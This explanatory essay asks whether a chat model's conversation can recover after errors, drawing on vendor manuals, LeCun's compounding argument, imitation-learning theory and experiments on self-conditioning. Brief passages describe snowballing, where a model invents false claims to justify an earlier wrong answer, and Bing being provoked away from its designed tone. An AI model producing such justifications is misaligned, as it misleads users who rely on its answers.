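# Can a conversation with a chat model be recovered once it has gone off track?

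## The advice to start again, and what it claims

A chat model is a language model trained to answer messages in a conversation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. Conversations with these models sometimes go off track, meaning that the model gives wrong answers, breaks the user's earlier instructions, or behaves in a way that the user or the developer does not want. The user can then write a correction and carry on, or restart by opening a new conversation, with or without a summary of the old one. Many users and several product manuals recommend restarting, some on the grounds that correcting is futile. The advice is plausible because of the way a chat model receives a conversation.

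### What the model reads before each reply

Language models generate text autoregressively, producing one token (a word or word piece) at a time based on all the text before it. In a chat, the text the model reads before writing its next reply is called the context. It contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, and the model's own earlier replies. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens the context to a working memory, distinct from the large body of data on which the company trained the model. The conversation does not change what the model learned in training, so earlier messages affect the next reply only because their text is still in the context.

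Software around the model supplies that text again each time. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who call Claude from their own applications, describes the interface as "stateless", meaning that the application sends the full history with every request. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes the same arrangement. Both companies also offer to keep the transcript on their own servers, so that the application sends only the newest message. The model still receives the whole conversation, and OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens as input. Anthropic adds that the earlier replies need not come from Claude. A programmer can write one and label it as the model's, so an experimenter can plant a specific error in a conversation and watch what follows.

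In symbols, let $s$ be the system prompt, $u_i$ the user's messages and $r_i$ the replies. The model draws its $k$-th reply from the distribution

$$p(r_k \mid s, u_1, r_1, u_2, r_2, \ldots, u_k).$$

A correction is one more $u$. It lengthens the list and deletes nothing from it.

Suppose a user asks when a train will arrive if it leaves at 9:40 and takes 2 hours and 35 minutes. The model wrongly replies 12:05. The user says the right time is 12:15, and the model accepts the correction and repeats 12:15. The user then asks whether there is time to catch a connection at 12:10. Before answering, the model reads the whole conversation, including the 12:05 in a reply labeled as its own. The right time now appears twice and the wrong time once, and the user has said which is right, so a capable model should answer that the user will miss the connection. But the wrong time remains an input to every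 later token, so the correction has to outweigh it in every reply for the rest of the conversation.

The transcript is not always complete. Companies train reasoning models to write out a long chain of working before they answer, and the user may never see it. Anthropic keeps the working from earlier turns in the context on some Claude models and removes it on others, so a wrong answer can stay in the context after the working behind it is gone. The context also has a maximum size, which is a million tokens for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, according to Anthropic's April 2026 guide *Using Claude Code*. As a session nears the limit, the software replaces the history with a summary, a step that programmers call compaction, and the summary may or may not include an earlier error.

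### Who gives the advice

Microsoft gave an early official version of this advice in February 2023, shortly after it put a chat model into its Bing search engine. The company explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long sessions "can confuse the underlying chat model". It capped sessions at five question-and-answer exchanges and told users to clear the context at the end of each session.

The most sweeping version of this advice comes from the manual of Roo Code, another programming assistant. Its page *Context Poisoning* advises users to regard a session as "disposable" once inaccurate or irrelevant data has entered the context and the model goes on to treat it as fact. Some users had asked for a prompt that would restore the model, but the developers answer that "no single prompt offers a lasting fix". Pasting the instructions in again can hide the damage for one or a few interactions,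 but the bad text stays in the history, and the developers expect the problem to return once the user asks for anything outside the narrow scope of the correction.

IBM's *Context poisoning*, from the manual of its programming assistant Bob, gives nearly the same advice as Roo Code. It says that a corrective prompt "might mask the problem for one or two exchanges" and that the reliable fix is to start a new task. Unlike Roo Code, IBM distinguishes a poisoned context from a single bad answer.

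These two manuals should not count as independent evidence, because they list the same five symptoms in the same order. Neither company reports a measurement. Both manuals name outdated comments in the user's code as a cause, but a restart clears only the transcript, so a new session that opens the file will read the same misleading comment. Both also mention alternatives to restarting. Roo Code tells users to delete a nonsensical tool result from the history before the model processes it. IBM writes that bad data keeps going back to the model until the user resets "or compacts" the session, although it also lists compaction among the causes.

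Anthropic's advice is more gradual. Its *Best practices*, also for Claude Code, tells users to correct the model as soon as they notice it going off track, because quick correction generally produces better solutions faster. They should clear the session and write a better first prompt only after two corrections of the same issue have failed. Anthropic claims that a clean session with such a prompt "almost always outperforms" a long one full of corrections, but it allows for exceptions, such as when the user is deep in one complex problem and the history is valuable. The April guide ranks another option, rewinding, ahead of correcting. The user goes back to a point before the failed attempt and asks again from there, and the software drops the later messages from the context.

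OpenAI, by contrast, tends to recommend staying in the same conversation for work on a single problem. Its *Best practices* for the programming assistant Codex says that "staying in the same thread is often better because it preserves the reasoning trail". It also warns that using one thread for a whole project leads to a bloated context and worse results. OpenAI's *Getting started with ChatGPT* (2026) advises beginners to refine a reply with follow-up questions, and the company elsewhere reserves new chats for a new task or a change of topic. Its *Troubleshooting ChatGPT error messages* does recommend a new chat when a long conversation has become slow or unresponsive, but this addresses a fault in the app rather than the quality of the answers.

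Google and GitHub also base their advice on whether the history is still relevant. Google Cloud's *Use the Gemini Code Assist chat* suggests clearing the history if it is "no longer relevant" to the user's aim. Google's *Manage sessions and history*, written for its command-line tool, describes how to rewind the conversation but keep the changed files, which is useful if "the code is good but the chat got off track". GitHub's *Optimize chat usage* tells programmers to stay in the same conversation while they debug the same error over several prompts, a situation in which a Roo Code user might discard the session.

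The large developers do not agree that a conversation is lost once it contains an error. Most of their advice to start again is for when the subject changes. In the guidance described here from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, only Anthropic recommends restarting after a set number of failed corrections.

Teachers and users have offered reasons for this advice. Course notes from the University of Delaware describe conversations in which the model misunderstood the first message and several turns were spent correcting it, leaving the right reading beneath the mistaken one. The notes suggest that opening a new chat with a clearer first message will often save time. Duke University's *Managing Context in Coding Agent Conversations* recommends a new chat when the model keeps returning to an old assumption. The blogger atzeus, in *Why arguing with a confused LLM makes things worse*, reasons from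 the way models learn to predict text. A conversation usually continues without confusion after one person corrects another's slip, but when one person is plainly confused and the other keeps correcting them, the most likely continuation is more confusion. On this view, one small correction works but a long argument backfires. This is a reasonable guess, but the post offers no data and acknowledges that training involves more than text prediction.

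Some users go further, including one in the forum thread *How are people managing context in Codex?* who gives up on a session as soon as compaction begins. Other popular advice, by contrast, is to keep the same conversation going. TechRadar's *I noticed ChatGPT slowly drifting off topic in long chats* recommends a short prompt that restates the goal every few messages.

### Three claims, and what would refute them

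"Don't bother correcting it, start again" can mean that correction does nothing, that it helps less than a restart would, or that a restart is the better choice once several corrections have failed. Someone can believe the third claim without believing either of the first two.

Partial recovery, in which replies after a correction are better than they would have been without it, would refute the claim that correction does nothing. To test for this, an experimenter copies an off-track conversation, adds a correction to one copy and a neutral message to the other, and compares what follows. The neutral copy is needed because some conversations recover without help. Few people who have written manuals claim that correction does nothing, and Roo Code and IBM both accept that it brings a short improvement. They deny lasting recovery, in which the improvement holds over later turns without another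 correction. Corrected conversations that stay right on later questions outside the scope of the correction would be evidence against them, since that is where Roo Code predicts a relapse. In the train example, asking about the connection would be a better test than asking for the arrival time again, which would be too easy.

The claim that correction helps less than a restart fails if recovery is full, meaning that replies after the correction are as good as those in a fresh conversation given the same information. If the corrected conversation contains the right arrival time, for example, the fresh one must contain it too, or the comparison favours correction. Anthropic's comparison favours the restart, because it sets a clean session with a better prompt against a long session with a worse one, and the better prompt might account for the whole gain. The claim would also fail if restarts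 did worse than corrections, which could happen where the old conversation held useful work that the new one lacks.

Suppose a model answers 90% of a set of questions correctly in fresh conversations, but only 40% after a conversation has gone off track. Recovery is partial if a correction raises accuracy to 70%, and full if it raises it to 90%. If accuracy reaches 90% but is back at 45% three turns later, the recovery was full at first but mostly didn't last. Researchers can't detect that decline if they check only the reply straight after the correction.

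The claim about repeated failure is the hardest to judge from experience. Suppose half of all errors are easy, so that any one correction has an 80% chance of fixing them, and half are hard, with a 10% chance each time. The first correction then works in 45% of conversations. After two corrections have failed, nearly all the remaining errors are hard, and the third correction works in about 13% of the remaining conversations. The success rate falls in this example even though the failed attempts do no harm, and a restart with the same odds per attempt would also work about 13% of the time. Someone who sees corrections fail repeatedly will naturally blame the conversation history, but the cause may be the difficulty of the problem.

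An experimenter could separate the two explanations by collecting conversations in which two corrections have already failed and randomly assigning each to a third correction or to a restart with the same information. If both did equally well for the same effort, the claim would be false. The comparison has to include effort because restarting can create extra work. Anthropic notes in the April guide that a new Claude Code session may have to reread files, which is slower and more expensive.

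### Three ways of being off track

Wrong answers, forgotten instructions and changed behavior all count as going off track, but they leave different things in the context and need different repairs.

After a model gives a wrong answer, its context contains something false and may not contain the right answer. Whether a correction works depends partly on whether the user supplies the right answer or only objects. It also depends on clean-slate performance, which is how well the model does on the same task with no earlier attempts in its context. If the model usually gets the problem wrong from a clean start, there is little to gain from restarting.

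Anthropic warns that Claude may start "forgetting" earlier instructions as the context fills up. The model has already followed a forgotten instruction, which is still in the context unless compaction has removed it, so the user does not need to supply new knowledge. A reminder, a message that restates the original goal or instructions, may be enough. An experimenter would measure its effect by how often later replies comply.

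A change in a model's behavior may not come from any single sentence. Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* quotes the company's 2023 account that in sessions of 15 or more questions, users could prompt or provoke Bing into replies out of line with its "designed tone", and that the model at times reflected the tone of the user's messages. In such cases, the pattern runs through many replies and through the user's messages as well. The user may also want the new behavior. One popular hypothesis, the "Waluigi effect", holds that this kind of change is irreversible.

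Fixing one kind of problem is therefore weak evidence that another can be fixed. A reminder that restores a forgotten format only brings back a rule the model could already follow, but a user who objects to a wrong calculation may be asking for something the model cannot do in any conversation. A hostile tone might persist after either message, because the exchanges that set it remain in the conversation.

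## Do errors compound when text is produced one token at a time?

The best-known argument that a language model cannot recover from its own errors comes from Yann LeCun, who was then chief AI scientist at Meta. His argument is about a single reply, but a conversation also grows by adding text and deleting none, so if the argument holds for tokens, a version of it should hold for turns.

### LeCun's argument and its assumptions

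LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides, draws all possible token sequences as a tree, with a smaller tree of correct answers inside it. Let $e$ be the probability that any one token takes the text out of the smaller tree. A text of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

If $e$ is 1%, a 100-token text is correct 37% of the time, and a 500-token text less than 1% of the time. LeCun concludes that autoregressive models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

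The formula assumes that $e$ is the same at every position, that errors are independent of one another, and that a text that has gone wrong stays wrong. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and asks whether those assumptions describe the systems that people run. LeCun himself calls independence "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. The trade outlet PPC Land reports that his slides for a New York University seminar in September 2025 added the words "assuming independence of errors" to the formula but kept the same conclusion.

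Fridman asked LeCun whether the model might be drawn toward the truth, since its training data should on average contain more truth than error. LeCun said no, because developers can train a model to answer perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but the remaining prompts are too numerous for any training to cover. His argument is about unusual prompts rather than long replies. A model could fail on the first token of its answer to a strange question even if it can answer common questions correctly at great length.

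The formula also sets no limit until someone measures $e$. For a 1,000-token reply to be right 90% of the time, the model can produce at most about one fatal token in 9,500. That is a demanding standard, but the argument doesn't rule it out.

### The return rate

Miranda suggests comparing LeCun's formula with a chain that has two states, on course and off course, and some chance at each step of getting back. The post proposes this as an experiment and reports no results. The same chain works for conversations. Let $s$ be the chance per turn that an on-track conversation slips, and let $r$ be the return rate, the chance per turn that a conversation now off track comes back. If $p_k$ is the share of conversations on track after $k$ turns, then

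$$p_{k+1} = (1-s)\,p_k + r\,(1-p_k).$$

When every conversation starts on track, the solution is

$$p_k = \frac{r}{r+s} + \frac{s}{r+s}\,(1-s-r)^k.$$

With a return rate of zero, this reduces to LeCun's formula, with turns in place of tokens. A 5% chance of slipping on each turn then leaves 13% of conversations on track after 40 turns, and the share keeps falling toward zero. With a return rate of 30%, the share settles at about 86% within ten turns and stays there however long the conversation runs.

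| Return rate per turn | On track after 10 turns | On track after 40 turns | On track in the long run | Average length of an off-track spell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 13% | 0% | never ends |
| 1% | 62% | 24% | 17% | 100 turns |
| 5% | 67% | 51% | 50% | 20 turns |
| 10% | 73% | 67% | 67% | 10 turns |
| 30% | 86% | 86% | 86% | about 3 turns |

The strong form of the advice to start again is the claim that the return rate is zero. That is hard to establish by watching ordinary conversations, because after ten turns a return rate of 1% looks almost the same as a return rate of zero. It works better to start with conversations already off track and count how many come back. Even then, an experimenter who saw no returns in 100 off-track turns could only conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below about 3%. A rate of 3% would still keep 38% of conversations on track in the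 long run.

The manuals of Roo Code and IBM make a weaker claim, that corrected conversations soon relapse. In the chain, a conversation that has come back would then be more likely to slip than one that never left. If the return rate is 30% but the chance of slipping after a return is 60% per turn instead of 5%, only a third of conversations are on track in the long run. An experiment that measured only the return rate would miss these relapses. The chain also treats the return rate as fixed, although there is evidence that it falls as errors accumulate.

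Slips can still do harm when the return rate is high. With a 5% chance of slipping per turn, 87% of conversations go off track at least once in 40 turns, whatever the return rate. LeCun's formula therefore suits work in which a single slip does permanent damage, such as sending a customer's records to the wrong address. If the user needs only a correct answer at the end of the conversation, the return rate matters more.

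### Do the assumptions hold?

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes that $e$ is constant. It argues that most of the risk sits in a few key tokens, and it replaces LeCun's formula with

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k},$$

where $k$ of the $n$ tokens are key. Take a reply of 1,000 tokens in which 20 key tokens each have a 1% chance of error and the other 980 have a 0.001% chance. The reply is correct 81% of the time. If every token carried the 1% risk, the figure would be below 0.01%.

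That large difference comes from the lower average error rate, not from the unevenness. A uniform error rate with the same average, about 0.02% per token, also gives 81%. Unevenness helps with long texts only if key tokens become rarer as the text grows, so that a report twice as long needs fewer than twice as many hard decisions. This is plausible for routine code, but less so for a mathematical proof in which every line depends on the last.

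The error rate per token can also rise with length. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) measured how badly two sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, misjudged the probability of sentences of different lengths. The misjudgment grew faster with length than a constant error per token would predict. This is evidence against a constant $e$, but it doesn't show that a model's earlier errors cause later ones, because the study used test sentences rather than the model's own output.

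Errors also aren't independent from one token to the next. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) found that models predicted the last digit of a product more accurately, and with more confidence, after correct earlier digits than after wrong ones. The earlier digits aren't needed for this prediction, because the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the numbers being multiplied.

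*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) treats this kind of dependence as harmful. The paper applies LeCun's formula, with an error rate of 5% per move, to puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, whose shortest solution takes $2^N-1$ moves for $N$ disks. The chance of success is 20% with five disks, which need 31 moves, and 0.15% with seven, which need 127. The paper calls independence a simplification but argues that the formula still gives an upper bound, because an error that makes the next step harder can only reduce the success rate.

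That does not follow if 5% is the average rate over all moves. A model could get every move wrong in one attempt out of twenty and every move right in the other nineteen. Its error rate per move would be 5%, but it would solve the puzzle 95% of the time at any length. When errors cluster in the same attempts, more attempts have no errors. Clustering also favors restarting, since a bad attempt stays bad while a new one will probably have no errors.

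The assumption of no return is the most important one for conversations. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) states it outright: "an early local error cannot be rolled back by the model itself". This is literally true, because the model cannot delete a token it has produced, but it can correct the error in later tokens. Suppose a model working out the arrival time of the 9:40 train writes "12:05", then adds "no, 9:40 plus two hours is 11:40, and another 35 minutes makes 12:15", and gives 12:15 as its answer. The answer is right even though the wrong time is still in the text.

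Whether this example breaks LeCun's argument depends on what counts as leaving the set of correct answers. If any false statement counts, $e$ may be fairly large, but the text can return to the set. If a text leaves the set only when no continuation could make it acceptable, it can't return by definition. But $e$ is then tiny, because a model can retract almost any false statement unless the reply has to end or the model has already done something irreversible. The argument requires both a large $e$ and no way back, and neither definition provides both.

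A model that can retract an error won't necessarily do so. It must notice the error and then produce the correction, and there is an old theoretical reason to doubt that it will.

### Exposure bias and the imitation bounds

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in text that people wrote. In this training, called teacher forcing, the model always reads the true preceding text, even where its own last prediction was wrong. When it later generates text, it reads its own output instead. A model trained only on human text may do worse after text of its own, a possible weakness called exposure bias. In discussing LeCun's argument, *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explains that after one error, the model bases all later tokens on a corrupted prefix (the text so far), and its predictions shift away from those it would make after correct text.

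The theory comes from imitation learning, in which a machine learns a task by copying recordings of an expert. A car trained on recordings of a good driver has few examples of steering back from the edge of the road, because a good driver seldom goes there. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can therefore compound, with a bound on the damage that grows with the square of the task's length.

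The reasoning takes only a few steps. Suppose the learner errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in situations the expert would visit, and the task has $T$ steps. In the worst case, one error takes the learner somewhere unfamiliar and it gets every later step wrong. An error at step $t$ then costs $T-t+1$ mistakes, so the expected total is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le T^2\varepsilon.$$

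With 100 steps and a 0.1% chance of error at each step, there would be 0.1 mistakes on average if errors were isolated. If each error also makes every later step wrong, the average is about 5.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the quadratic growth can really happen. They cite an example in sequence prediction whose expected number of mistakes is

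$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac12.$$

At an error rate of 0.1%, this formula gives 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps and 17.7 in 200. The two-state chain produces the same formula when its slip rate and return rate both equal $\varepsilon$. Mistakes can therefore grow almost quadratically even when the return rate is above zero, if it is as low as the slip rate, at least until the share of wrong steps approaches its ceiling of one half.

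The bound improves when mistakes can be undone. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterward. Ross and colleagues prove that the learner's total loss then exceeds the expert's by at most $uT\varepsilon$. If the expert could get back on course within a few steps, $u$ stays small and the extra loss grows at most in proportion to length. But $\varepsilon$ now means the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches by itself, including those that follow its own mistakes. So even when mistakes are easy to undo, the learner must know what to do after making one. Their method, DAgger, teaches this by running the learner, asking the expert what to do in each situation the learner reached, and retraining on the enlarged set of examples. Some developers now use a similar idea to train language models to recover from mistakes.

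A user who corrects a chat model does part of the expert's job by supplying the right answer for one turn. The model then has to continue without the user's help while the error is still in its context, and the improved bound applies only if the model handles such contexts well.

Later theory is more optimistic about plain imitation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied imitation with the logarithmic loss, the usual training objective for language models, which penalizes a model more the less probability it gave to the expert's choice. They proved that the learner's shortfall need not grow with length if the total reward is fixed, the same parameters serve every step, and some setting of those parameters reproduces the expert. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, this is because training limits the chance of deviating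 anywhere in a whole demonstration, and that limit depends on the number of demonstrations and not directly on their length. In LeCun's notation, $e$ shrinks as $n$ grows.

Experiments by Foster and colleagues supported this in two settings, a walking simulation and an Atari game. As they varied the length of the task from 50 to 500 steps, the shortfall stayed flat or shrank. But when they trained a small GPT-2 model to complete strings of nested brackets, scoring each string as valid or invalid, the shortfall grew with length. They attribute this to the longer task being harder to learn, and found that a rough measure of the required model's complexity also grew with length. Still, the bracket test is the closest of the three to a chat reply because it uses text. There is also no guarantee that some setting of a chat model's parameters reproduces the behavior of the people who wrote its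 training data.

### What a model does after bad text

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested the claim directly on language models in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*. They reasoned that if a model's own text makes its later writing worse, the model should write much better when it continues human text instead, and the difference should grow with the length of the text it continues.

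The researchers trained a 16-layer model on Wikipedia articles, gave it the first 20 tokens of an article, and added a prefix of 20 to 60 tokens written either by people or by the model. The model then wrote 20 more tokens, which the researchers scored with standard measures of quality and diversity. Human prefixes improved the scores by about 1% at most, and the improvement did not grow substantially as the prefix got longer. On a scale from 0 to 5, human raters gave continuations of 20-token prefixes 3.74 for quality when the prefix was human and 3.72 when it was the model's own. For 60-token prefixes, the scores were 3.61 and 3.59. The gap in consistency with the preceding text was larger, at about 3%, but it did not clearly grow with prefix length either.

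Next, He and colleagues deliberately damaged the prefixes. Shuffling the words of a human prefix lowered the model's score on one quality measure by 6% to 10%, with longer shuffled prefixes doing more harm. Replacing 30% of the tokens at random lowered it by about 10%. To see whether the damage would grow or fade, the researchers let the model continue from the shuffled text and scored only the later part of what it wrote. The drop in quality shrank steadily as the model wrote more. The researchers call this self-recovery and suggest that it may prevent errors from accumulating in ordinary generation.

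This is good evidence that the return rate is above zero for fluency, but not for truth. One of the sample prompts begins an article about Frank Headlam, an air vice marshal. Continuing from a prefix it had generated itself, the model wrote that he became chief flying instructor at "Moth City" and flew Japanese Zero fighters. The raters judged whether text was grammatical, informative and logical, and the automatic measures compared it with other Wikipedia text, so nobody checked the facts. A model that returns from scrambled words to fluent but invented text counts as recovered by these measures, but a user who asks for an arrival time needs the correct one. The model was also small by current standards and had no training in conversation.

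He et al. also concede that a model that completely ignored its context would pass their test. A chat model that attended less to the earlier conversation would be less vulnerable to old errors, but it would also make less use of the user's corrections.

### When the failure lies in training

LeCun's argument assumes that a model is nearly always right about the next token and that small errors then accumulate. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue that this overlooks tasks on which teacher forcing never produces an accurate next-token predictor, so the problem exists before generation begins.

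Suppose a model is given a map with several roads leading out from a central town and must write out the route to a named village. Only the first step requires planning, because the model has to work out which road ends at that village. Each later step just follows the road. During training the model always sees the true first step, so it can predict the rest of the route by following the road and never learns to plan. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) summarizes this failure with two terms. Following the road is a "Clever Hans cheat", named after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues, and the first step is an "indecipherable token" because training no longer teaches the model how to choose it.

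At generation time, the model guesses the first step of a route and then follows that route correctly to the wrong destination. The later steps add no new errors, although the result looks like compounding because a long wrong answer began with one bad token. A fresh attempt would only be another guess. Bachmann and Nagarajan found this failure in two different model architectures on a minimal planning task that is easy to learn in principle. They report preliminary evidence that training a model to predict several tokens at once can fix it.

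Starting again with a clean context removes the cause of the error when a model's own earlier text has misled it, but not when the model never learned the task. In the second case, the user would do better to supply the missing decision ("take the northern road") than to start again.

### Long replies and long tasks

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues described a form of compounding error they called snowballing. A model gives a wrong answer at the start of its reply and then makes further false claims to justify it, including some that it can identify as false when asked about them separately.

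*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) cites this work in support of a simple model of errors that carry over. The chance of failure at each step is a base rate $\bar q$ plus an amount proportional to the failures expected so far, which gives

$$q_t \approx \bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1},$$

where $c$ is the strength of the effect. With a base rate of 1% and $c$ at 5%, the chance of failure reaches 6.7% by the fortieth step. The paper presents this as an intuition, does not fit it to data, and notes that its own experiments cannot test it directly. The formula also has no term for recovery, so an error does the same harm whether or not the model later retracts it.

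Snowballing depends partly on the order of writing. A model that answers first and explains afterward commits to an answer before working it out. A reasoning model can reach a wrong result, check it and change course before it answers, as in the train example above. *Beyond Exponential Decay* describes such self-correction as routine. If errors only accumulated, the extra working should make answers worse, because every additional token would be another chance to fail. Extra tokens do add risk, but they also give the model more computation. LeCun himself notes in the Fridman interview that the computation a model uses for an answer is proportional to the number of tokens it writes.

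Comparisons of models with and without written reasoning suggest that its benefit is large. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). It reports each model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For the best models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it was about three minutes.

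Horizons are far longer when models can write, run programs and look at the results. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation organization METR, estimates horizons from more than a hundred software tasks and puts that of GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The two sets of figures come from different tasks, and METR's systems have tools as well as written reasoning, so the gap does not measure the value of reasoning alone.

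These results are hard to reconcile with a sizable $e$ and errors that can't be repaired. If a system writes 100,000 tokens during a task and succeeds half the time, LeCun's formula implies a rate of one fatal token in about 144,000. More likely, such systems make many mistakes and repair them. METR describes a typical multi-hour task as debugging a complex system in which "each fix reveals new problems". The tasks are well specified, though, and the model can tell that something is wrong when a program crashes. In a conversation about history or law, it gets no such signal unless the user provides one, so METR's horizons are little evidence of how well models recover from errors that nobody points out.

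METR's repeated runs also show that failure is not just bad luck at individual tokens. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had been a coin toss, all six would have had the same result on only about 3% of the tasks, not two-thirds. Each run starts with a clean context, so restarting several times did not help on the tasks GPT-5 always failed.

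## How a model's earlier errors affect its later answers

There is good reason to expect a model's earlier errors to make its later answers worse. If a prompt lists several English words, each followed by its French translation, and ends with one more English word, a language model will usually continue with the French. Researchers call this ability to pick up a task from examples in-context learning. The model's own replies also serve as examples, so a history full of wrong answers may lead it to give more of them.

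### How models copy from their context

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, traced part of this ability to a simple mechanism. Nearly all chat models are transformers, networks whose layers contain many attention heads. For each token, an attention head brings forward information from relevant earlier tokens. An induction head finds an earlier place where the current token appeared and makes the token that followed it there more likely to come next. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", induction heads make "sat on the mat" a more likely continuation.

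An induction head works with an attention head in an earlier layer. The earlier head adds information about the previous token to each token, and the induction head uses this information to find what followed the current token earlier in the text and make it more likely to come next. This works for any pair of tokens, even random ones, so it also works for wrong answers. If a model has written "you arrive at 12:05" and later writes "you arrive at" again, an induction head will make 12:05 more likely, and other parts of the model have to counteract this if the user has corrected the time.

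It is less certain how much of in-context learning these heads explain. Olsson and colleagues found that switching them off in small models reduced in-context learning, but their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) attributes this learning to a different kind of head, which carries a compact representation of the task. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight small models it examined, and switching off the top one impaired copying. But switching off the feed-forward block in the same layer, which contains no attention heads, did at least as much damage. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the mechanism is more complex in larger models, but the principle of retrieving whatever followed a similar passage still holds.

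Copying can also make further copying more likely. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied why language models get stuck repeating a sentence, which people almost never do in writing. They repeated sentences up to 100 times in a model's context and tracked the probability of each token. One earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens, and further copies raised it almost steadily until it leveled off. The effect was stronger for sentences that had a higher probability to begin with. Models tend to generate text to which they assign a high probability, so their own output is especially prone to this kind of loop.

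The effect is also strong in larger models. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, repeated the sentence "Answer is A" to LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, and the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. They found the same pattern in 11 models with up to 65 billion parameters, even for strings of random tokens. Repeating only two adjacent tokens while the text around them changed raised the probability of the second from about 0 to 0.4 within several repetitions. This reinforcement grew with model size.

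Yan and colleagues attribute the tendency to repeat to the training text. In English Wikipedia, the more often a word has appeared in a passage, the more likely it is to appear again, so a model that predicts text well should learn to predict repetition. This tendency also helps a model keep to the answer format shown in its examples, so removing it would take away some of the model's ability to follow a user's examples.

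More copies of a text don't always make a model more likely to repeat it, though. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) tested 13 models on text that contained a repeated block. One clause after the block, the probability of the repeated word peaked early and had fallen by the thirtieth copy in every model. Directly after the block, the probability rose and then leveled off. In a conversation, a user's message usually separates an old error from the next answer, so the loops that Xu and colleagues studied are probably a worst case.

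### What wrong examples do inside the model

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, tested how false examples in a prompt affect a model's accuracy. They gave models up to 40 labeled examples of tasks such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. Some prompts had only correct labels, while others had labels that were all wrong in a consistent way, so that every positive sentence carried the same false label. With 40 examples, the accuracy of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 percentage points lower after wrong labels than after correct ones. When only half of the labels were wrong, the gap was 12 points.

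The model was following the false pattern rather than guessing at random. On tasks with more than two possible labels, it chose the label the false pattern predicted about twice as often after 40 wrong examples as at the start.

Halawi and colleagues then read the model's predictions from its intermediate layers. Accuracy was similar after correctly and incorrectly labeled examples in the early layers and diverged only in later ones. When they skipped the layers after the sixteenth, GPT-J's accuracy after incorrect labels rose from 37% to 48%. They also found late attention heads that copied the incorrect labels. Removing five of these heads closed 39% of the accuracy gap between correct and incorrect labels on average, with little effect on prompts with correct labels.

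This is encouraging for recovery because it suggests that wrong examples can override a model's ability to answer correctly without destroying it. But the models were small and old, and the false examples were part of a prompt rather than the model's own replies in a conversation.

### The running-sum experiment

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether a model's own errors have the same effect, using a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The context contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. On each turn, the user sends one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and replies with the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and 57. In the main experiments, the model had to answer without writing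 out any working.

The researchers scored each turn by whether the model made the right change to its previous total, because comparing each reply with the true sum would have marked every total after the first error as wrong. For example, if the model had wrongly answered 87 for "alarm", 56 would count as correct on the next turn.

Sinha and colleagues tested several sizes of two open model families, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate could explain this, but accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. The models were almost perfect over long runs at looking up numbers or adding pairs of them, so the errors came from combining these steps while keeping a running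 total.

Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation grew longer or because it contained errors. To separate the two causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history is fully correct, any decline since the first turn must come from length. Any further decline when a history of the same length contains errors must come from the errors.

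Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even with a correct history, and it fell further as the share of wrong replies in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call the further drop self-conditioning, meaning that a model makes more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones.

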